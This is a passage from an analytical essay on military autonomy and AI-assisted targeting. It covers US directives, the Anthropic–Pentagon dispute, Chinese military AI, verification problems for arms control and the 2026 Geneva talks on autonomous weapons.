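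One strike hit a girls' school. According to NOTUS, the Americans had labelled it a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date. Human approval does not prevent that kind of mistake if the approver relies on the same record as the software. Someone would have had to question the record, perhaps by checking a recent image, and there is time to do that when the target is a building. The reports do not establish that AI put the school on the target list, and a staff of 2,000 working with old data could have made the same error.

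The enemy's speed explains only some of the hurry. Iranian mobile launchers could fire and drive away, so finding them quickly saved lives. But the United States chose when to start, and it could have attacked fewer buildings on the first day. Commanders wanted to hit many targets at once, before Iran could disperse its forces or recover. That is a sound military reason for moving quickly, but the attacker still controlled the pace.

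The American armed forces are extending this use of AI. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April that allows AI a larger role in designating targets. By June, the Pentagon was planning a tool that would offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a similar shift in many countries, including the use of AI to weigh expected harm to civilians.

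### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate and, as the online defence magazine War on the Rocks points out, it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. For the most sensitive weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before the weapon reaches units.

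| Weapon | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at objects | No |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, firing only at objects | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects | No |
| Searches for enemy vehicles or soldiers and attacks them by itself | Yes, twice |
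| Existing weapon that engineers modify to select its own targets | Yes, twice |
| Mines and cyberweapons | The directive does not apply |

The exemptions for defence closely match the argument from speed, while most autonomous weapons for slower tasks need review by the senior officials. The rule also covers modifications, so a software update that let a drone like the Altius attack without human approval would need the full review. In an urgent case the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, so a war could quickly remove this obstacle.

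The official who spoke to NOTUS said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, which is the common misreading of it. The statement may be more accurate as a description of practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offence, though the Pentagon has not outright denied doing so and is developing candidates, including an armed autonomous jet ski.

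An internal policy also depends on people following it. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon did not always closely follow its own guidelines for responsible AI in weapons and other AI projects (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to build human control into the hardware and software. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

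NSPM-11 is mostly about buying AI faster. It accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without giving an example, and promises the United States a lasting lead over them. But it does not tell the Pentagon to take people out of decisions. It calls for systems that respect the chain of command and are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop, who can intervene but does not approve each attack, would meet that definition.

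Some senators would like firmer rules. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could then no longer drop the phrase alone, though the draft does not define appropriate judgement either. NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and would require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the committee, told NOTUS that any policy would have to take account of what adversaries were doing.

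### A command for autonomous warfare

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Under a memorandum of 30 November, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress would normally have to pass legislation first, but according to the memorandum, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if it does not.

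Officials barely mention reaction time in their case for the command. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, with engineers and soldiers working together. The memorandum refers to "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. A remotely piloted drone can do that as well as an autonomous one, and much of what the new command will buy may be remotely piloted.

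The command could still make autonomy harder to stop. Hegseth is creating new military careers in robotics, and officers who enter them will have a professional interest in the weapons they operate. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for it for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much, though Congress need not grant it. At the same event Hegseth put Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Elon Musk among the directors of a project to identify the technologies that future wars will require. Hughes would see the early stages of momentum in these changes, and MacKenzie would recognise the habit of letting the builders of a technology forecast the need for it.

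### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025, fits the speed argument better than any other current American programme. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In May 2025 Trump estimated that the whole project would cost $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years.

Suppose an enemy missile burns for 180 seconds. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and the nearest interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it, 15 seconds remain for a decision. A person could press a button in that time but not investigate anything. Emil Michael had this sort of case in mind with his 90-second scenario.

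As with the warship's radar, more equipment would allow more time. If interceptors were close enough to arrive in 90 seconds, the decision could take 45 seconds. But the area one interceptor can cover grows with the square of the distance it can fly, so cutting the flight time from 120 seconds to 90 would require about 78 per cent more interceptors (120² ÷ 90² = 1.78), and each one is expensive. The government could also decide beforehand by switching the shield to automatic in a crisis, as a ship's crew can.

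The shield might mistake a rival's satellite launch for an attack, so Michael's argument that mistakes in space carry little risk does not cover every mistake. A shield over an entire country probably falls outside the directive's exemption for local defence, in which case it would have to pass the senior review.

### Anthropic's refusal

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to delay such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that they might one day be important for national defence, but argued that today's models were not reliable enough.

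The Pentagon replied that the law, not a supplier, should decide what its forces may do. Its spokesman said it did not want to build weapons that operated without human involvement. Michael gave a different impression on the podcast, where he said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy because it was coming. Both men could have been sincere, since a department may want to keep open an option it has no current plan to use.

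On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to replace it. Hegseth declared Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic's lawyer said was typically used for firms from adversary countries. The label keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. In one of its briefs, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes.

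| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | In March, suspended the designation | In April, refused to suspend it |
| Later events | In August, ruled the designation unlawful | In May, judges sounded sceptical of Anthropic at a hearing |
| Position by December | Government expected to appeal | No final ruling reported |

The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and had denied it a fair procedure. After the designation, the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract and discussing the use of a newer Anthropic model, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The judges in Washington saw more at stake for the government. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes their view that a court should hesitate to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during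 an active military conflict". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes the later hearing. The OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still treating the company as a risk in early September, after the California ruling.

The dispute gives little reason to think one supplier can hold back autonomy. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses, and its contract bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it can largely decide how far the limit applies.

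Even widespread reluctance among suppliers would not stop a determined buyer. If each of five companies had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). With ten companies, the chance falls to 11 per cent. NSPM-11 makes unanimous refusal less likely by telling agencies to bring in models from several vendors. It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, and it orders agencies to drop companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

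Anthropic had some temporary leverage because the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. The Pentagon gave itself six months, and American forces reportedly used the model in Iran during that time. Anthropic's refusal also brought an obscure directive to public attention just before Congress began drafting its rules. The refusal would have had less effect on drones, because software that recognises a truck is small, widely available and can be built without a leading language model. Companies like Anthropic have more influence over the programs that analyse intelligence and propose targets, and Claude was already doing some of that work when the dispute began.

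### China's caution about its own commanders

Since 2018, Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous lethal weapons. A Chinese working paper of 2022 divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds. The unacceptable kind has five features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working off switch would seem acceptable, so the position restricts China very little. Britain's old definition of autonomy had a similar effect.

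Purchases give a better idea of what the PLA wants. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. Much of the buying was for intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in uncrewed vehicles. More recently, Reuters found Chinese military tenders that mentioned the language model DeepSeek. It also described researchers in Xi'an who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Their claim is about planning in a laboratory, so it is little evidence of which decisions a Chinese general would let the system make.

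*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, also of Georgetown, reviews 59 journal articles by Chinese defence writers and finds many concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not understand or trust. These are the writers' views, not the PLA's policy. If practical concerns count as scruples, the articles are evidence against the assumption in NSPM-11 that America's rivals have few scruples about human oversight.

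Politics could make China either more or less willing to automate military decisions. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with commanders in its units. A party that guards its control this way has reason to dislike autonomous weapons. But it also distrusts its officers. Official Chinese commentary has long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In January 2026 Beijing announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, its most senior general. Leaders with such a low opinion of their officers might welcome software that sends more information to the top and leaves fewer decisions to junior commanders, which would centralise human control rather than end it.

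All this evidence is indirect, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and nobody has seen its forces choose between a slow human decision and a fast automatic one in combat. American officials who cite Chinese practice as a reason to hurry are mostly referring to China's ambitions.

### Speed, jamming, cost and careers

| Function | Main pressure to automate | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
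| Steering a drone in the last seconds | Jamming and low hit rates | Choose the target before the drone takes over |
| Choosing moving targets beyond radio range | Jamming and distance | Set the area and kind of target; only isolated cases reported |
| Finding and ranking targets for a campaign | Volume of data, shortage of staff, wish to strike many targets at once | Approve strikes, in an unknown amount of time |
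| Stopping missiles | Speed and numbers | Switch the system on and supervise it |
| Building large drone forces | Cost, rivalry, budgets and careers | Decide what to buy and what rules to set |

Missile defence is the only one of these that clearly fits the claim that war has become too fast for people. In 2017, Allen and Husain predicted "hyperwar", in which humans make almost no decisions. This has not happened in Ukraine or Iran, although AI has improved enormously since then.

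Competition has driven automation in Ukraine. Each side's jammers made the other's old drones less useful, and guidance software spread because it worked. But after nearly five years of war, a person still picks the target in the typical strike. This counts against the prediction that autonomy will soon cover every function under pressure. It is weaker evidence that the armies are holding back, because neither may yet have a machine it would trust to pick targets.

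Both armies also have a practical reason to keep a person involved. They use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and personnel carriers, so recognising a T-72 isn't enough to identify it as an enemy tank. A Ukrainian commander can set a drone to attack any tank in an area with no Ukrainian tanks. This works far behind Russian lines but is much riskier near the front.

Human control looks least secure in the preparation of target lists. If an army removes the approval step from a drone, engineers, lawyers and sometimes journalists can identify the change. But an army can give its officers 500 proposed targets a day instead of 50 without making such a clear change, and can still truthfully report that a human approved every one. The staff of 2,000 who once did this work were slow and expensive, but there were many more chances for someone who knew better to catch a bad record.

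## What limits on military autonomy could survive competition?

Commanders in Ukraine still choose most of their targets, but no agreement with Russia requires them to, and they could leave more of the choices to software as it improves. For a limit to be more durable, both sides would have to want it and have some way to tell whether the other was complying.

### What makes a weapon easy to limit

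In their CNAS study of past arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth ask whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want a limit when they fear a weapon in an enemy's hands more than they value it in their own. That depends on the weapon's military value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important factor, and on its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians, and threats to political order or to stability in a crisis. A limit can work when it is clear, armies can obey it in battle, rivals can see whether others obey it, and few states have to agree.

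| Factor | What makes a limit easier | How military autonomy compares |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon adds little, or another can replace it | High against missiles and jamming, low for nuclear launch |
| Horror | It causes unusual wounds or kills at random | Mixed: the wounds are ordinary, but many people object to a machine choosing whom to kill |
| Disruption | It could start or widen a war that nobody wants | Favours limits where a flash war is possible |
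| Clarity | One plain line, such as "no gas" | Poor for autonomy in general, better for particular uses |
| Ability to comply | Armies can obey the rule and still fight | Poor where jamming cuts off the operator |
| Verification | Rivals can see or measure violations | Poor for almost anything that depends on software |
| Number of parties | A few states control the weapon | Nine states for nuclear launch, but dozens of states and armed groups for small drones |

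A general limit on military autonomy therefore has poor prospects, and horror at autonomous weapons helps campaigners less than they might hope. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth build on, found that weapons tend to escape regulation if doctors already know how to treat the wounds. A drone's grenade does the same damage whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Opponents of autonomous weapons can't point to a new kind of injury, as opponents of blinding lasers could, so they have to argue about who decides and what goes wrong. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes this case, warning that users will probably not know whom or what the weapons will hit, or when and where.

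Clarity has improved a little. In 2024 the US government told the United Nations that states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing, and so about what the talks should produce. The definition that experts agreed on in September 2026 settles some of this disagreement. But it only describes autonomous weapons, and negotiators would still have to decide which ones to prohibit.

According to CNAS, states can find it easier to limit a weapon while it is new, because their armed forces don't yet depend on it and few officers will fight to keep it. That advantage will shrink as the American Autonomous Warfare Command grows.

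### The update problem

When a software update removes a drone's approval step, the drone keeps the same camera, radio and explosive. It looks the same in satellite images and to an inspector holding it, and the operator's console can stay in place.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements nuclear inspectors could use. For example, the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. According to the paper, nobody can yet examine a neural network and show how it will behave with evidence that all experts would accept.

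Inspectors can more easily check whether software contains an approval step than predict everything a network might do. Suppose a state has secretly altered 1 per cent of its drones. Inspectors who examine the software of 300 drones at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the state could update the whole fleet after they leave, so even inspectors who examined every drone could not be sure what software the fleet would run the following week.

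CNAS suggests a device that continuously monitors the software and reports any change. This would produce many alarms, because armies often update their drones' software to cope with new jammers. CNAS also warns that a harmless update just before a conflict could convince a rival that cheating had begun.

States could also build the approval step into a chip that no update can rewrite. A state could still replace the chips, but replacing 100,000 of them would take factories and probably months. This may be the most promising technical idea because it would restore some of the delay that Finland faces in making mines again. But rivals would first have to agree on a chip that both trusted, and each would have to let inspectors look inside its weapons, which might show the inspectors how to jam them.

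Records of attacks could also help. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed log of each attack, including the operator's command. A program would turn each record into a short code, called a hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The army would hand over the code at once but keep the record secret. If a rival questioned an attack, inspectors could open that one record and check it against the code. But a state could leave attacks out of the log, and an operator who approved 500 targets without looking at them would still produce valid records.

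### Limiting what inspectors can see

States could limit features that are visible and hard to change instead of inspecting software. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones would be much easier to verify than a rule about software, but hardly any army would accept one after the war in Ukraine.

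Limits on range or numbers work better for large weapons than for small ones. Inspectors can use satellite images to count uncrewed warships in a harbour, but not drones in a warehouse. A limit on target types is usually a limit on software, but some sensors can detect only certain targets. The Harpy, for example, can't hunt people because it looks for radar signals. States could restrict autonomous weapons to sensors of that kind, and an inspector could check a weapon by taking it apart. But states would have to give up the camera-guided weapons that armies fighting in Ukraine most want.

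### Four limits compared

| Limit | Advantage a state gives up | Could a rival see cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Little, if enough of its weapons would survive an attack | Almost never |
| No autonomous attacks on people | A lot in a land war, little at sea or in the air | Sometimes, from a pattern of attacks |
| Autonomous attacks only within a set area and time | Some, mainly far behind the front | Partly, from wreckage and battery size |
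| Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems | Almost none in peacetime | Usually, because its own forces are there |

**Nuclear launch.** CNAS points out that a rival probably could not observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system. That would ruin many agreements, but a state would gain very little by secretly breaking a ban on automatic launch. An automatic trigger deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that hides its trigger loses most of the benefit. A hidden trigger would still guarantee retaliation if the state's leaders died, but officers in a bunker can do that too.

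Nuclear states have already promised human control in various forms, but they have been less willing to accept terms written by others. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia opposed two UN committee resolutions in November 2025 on the risks of military AI, including in nuclear forces.

**Attacks on people.** *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The distinction between people and objects is fairly clear, and the Pentagon already uses it when it exempts supervised defences from senior review only if they fire at objects. A navy or an air force would lose little under the rule, but an army could lose a great deal, because drones in Ukraine hunt individual soldiers, and jammers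 protect those soldiers as well as vehicles.

The line is also less clear when soldiers are in a truck. A rule about objects would let a drone destroy the truck and kill everyone in it, so it would protect people on foot much better than people in vehicles. A rival might suspect cheating if drones kept hitting individuals where jamming blocked every radio link and nobody had found any optical fibre, but it would have trouble proving its suspicion. This limit would probably last about as well as the landmine ban has, holding between states that do not expect to fight each other on land and weakening when they do.

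States could also allow autonomous attacks only within a defined area and for a short period. A drone flying at 100 km per hour with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide searches about 8 square kilometres in ten minutes and 250 in five hours. A commander with recent images can check 8 square kilometres for civilians and friendly troops. Checking 250 is much harder, and the images may be out of date by the end of the flight. Tight limits on area and time therefore address much of the Red Cross's concern about not knowing what a weapon will hit.

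An army that kept its weapons to a search box would miss some of the moving targets far behind the front, where autonomy helps most. CNAS found that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some conditions, which is a bad sign for this limit. Unlike the submarine rules, though, a search box doesn't endanger the people who obey it. The limit is more likely to fail because commanders gradually enlarge the box, from ten minutes to 20 and then to an hour, with each step looking reasonable. Rivals could measure a captured drone's battery and see where drones came down, but they would rarely know what limits the crew had set.

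CNAS suggests that states agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, and on how armed ones should signal before they use force. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a good precedent. The American and Soviet navies gave up no ships under it, but they promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met regularly to discuss complaints.

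A navy can see violations directly, without knowing how the other side's program works. An update could change a ship's behaviour overnight, but the other navy would notice at the next encounter. These rules wouldn't limit autonomy in wartime. They could still prevent two machines from starting a flash war by misreading each other, and states would give up almost nothing by adopting them, so these rules are the easiest of the four to recommend.

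### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. An expert group met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The report defines autonomous weapons and calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

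Supporters of a treaty wanted to turn these points into law quickly. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate on 22 October. The Ireland-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by that year's annual meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the review conference in November.

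The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. Edwards quotes its working paper of 4 November, which gave several reasons:

- States could adopt non-binding rules faster, and update them as technology changed.
- A treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it.
- Nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or needed new prohibitions.
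- Used properly, autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, so states should not "hamper responsible innovation".

Russia had given similar reasons in September. Its delegate said that existing humanitarian law fully applied to weapons that use AI, that Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that these weapons had big advantages. He agreed that people must keep control, but wanted each state to choose how. A rule on those terms would be almost impossible to enforce, since a state could claim that any arrangement it used counted as control.

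Russia also used procedure to resist. According to another United Nations transcript, in September it accepted the rules for a preparatory meeting only on the understanding that campaign groups would not accuse states of anything. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate".

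At the conference that ended on 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus rather than negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the target. JURIST reports that experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. It also reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

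In these statements, Russia and the United States said that they did not need new law and that the weapons were useful. Neither argued that competition made limits impossible, but the American objection to separate rules for countries that ratify comes close to an argument from competition. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the United States worried that a treaty would hold back the countries that complied.

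The American case for non-binding rules is better than campaigners tend to admit. CNAS found that legal status made little or no difference to whether past agreements worked, because governments complied for fear that others would respond in kind if they didn't. A voluntary rule that Russia, China and the United States all followed would limit military autonomy more than a treaty none of them joined. But the United States has not yet offered a voluntary rule that would stop it doing anything it plans to do, and five more years of talks could easily end without such a rule.

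The treaty's supporters could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. Russia said using another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty might influence buyers, manufacturers and even some countries that didn't join, but it would not bind the armies most likely to fight with autonomous weapons. Agreement could still become more likely. CNAS counted 17 different years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading powers met to discuss arms control, though they often achieved very little.

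### Does believing in a race start one?

Officials who think limits are hopeless have little reason to work for them, so this belief may help make the limits fail. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has made this argument about AI in general. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he disputed the claim that the United States and China were already racing each other to superintelligence.

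CNAS argues that armed forces will be reluctant to rule out any use of AI if they think of it as "game-changing." If they also imagine that it is superhumanly precise and reliable, they may overlook the dangers that would otherwise make them want a limit.

In the stag hunt described earlier, a state's beliefs about its rival can change the outcome. With those payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose both are 70 per cent sure, so both hold back. If speeches about the inevitable rise of autonomous weapons then lower their confidence to 60 per cent, both automate and the prediction comes true. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because both states would automate anyway.

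The "missile gap" is an imperfect historical example of how mistaken fear of an arms race can help start one. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, American intelligence had learned that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Fear was only one cause, since the American armed services also wanted the missiles and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to build, especially after backing down over Cuba in 1962.

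But a state that wrongly trusts its rival to hold back may lose a war, and the payoffs in the stag hunt reflect this. If it holds back while its rival automates, it gets 0 instead of 1. If it automates when its rival would have held back, it gets 1.5 instead of 2. The first mistake loses twice as much as the second, so caution is reasonable. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme.

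So governments need to do more than talk in a friendlier way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That is a far larger advantage than drones would give, but the difficulties are similar. An aggressive government can pretend to be restrained until it is ready, and a sincere one can be replaced at the next election. The paper suggests commitments that a state would harm itself by breaking, and points out that restraint also benefits the state practising it if rivals become less likely to attack out of fear.

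For drones, a costly commitment might mean buying aircraft designed around a human pilot and training thousands of pilots to fly them. A rival could see some of this, and reversing it would be expensive. Keeping a tested autonomous mode in reserve would limit the damage if the rival cheated, but it could also alarm the rival.

The argument that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling is strongest where states would prefer mutual restraint but don't trust each other, which may be the case for weapons that attack people or threaten nuclear forces. It applies little to a ship with 13 seconds to stop a missile, because the crew would want an automatic mode even if nobody had ever called autonomy inevitable.

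### What delay is worth

Permanent restraint is hard to achieve, but states can gain a lot from temporary restraint. Suppose that if two rivals automated their forces, the annual chance of an accidental war between them would rise by half a percentage point. By waiting 15 years, they would avoid about a 7 per cent chance of such a war (1 − 0.995¹⁵), even if they faced the same added risk each year after automating.

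Waiting is riskier if the rival secretly cheats. Suppose the chance of a deliberate war is 2 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over 15 years. If the state that waited is 5 percentage points more likely to lose such a war, its overall chance of defeat rises by about 1.3 points. If autonomy is decisive and the state is 45 points more likely to lose, its overall chance of defeat rises by about 12 points. Delay is therefore a good choice for a useful weapon but possibly a terrible one for a decisive weapon. States have roughly followed this pattern in the past.

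A delay can also outlast the reason for wanting the weapon. South Africa's enemies left the region, and the Soviet tank armies went home before the neutron bomb reached Europe. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival in powerful AI only needs to believe that restraint will last until the balance of power changes, not forever. A delay in autonomous weapons could give engineers time to make target recognition more reliable, and negotiators time to work on chips and logs that both sides trust.

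An agreement to wait should probably not have a fixed end date. Near the end, each side would know the other had little time left to punish cheating, so both would start preparing early. A limit that renews automatically unless someone gives notice avoids this, although the landmine treaty shows that the notice period must be chosen carefully.

In Geneva, states agreed to delay the rules, while armies remain free to develop and deploy autonomous weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had warned in an interview carried by ThePrint that if states waited, "We will be overtaken by technological developments." Two more years of talks will be useful if they produce a text that the major powers accept. In the meantime, more units will train with these weapons and more companies will sell them, so a limit that would be easy to adopt in 2026 could be a good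 deal harder by 2028.
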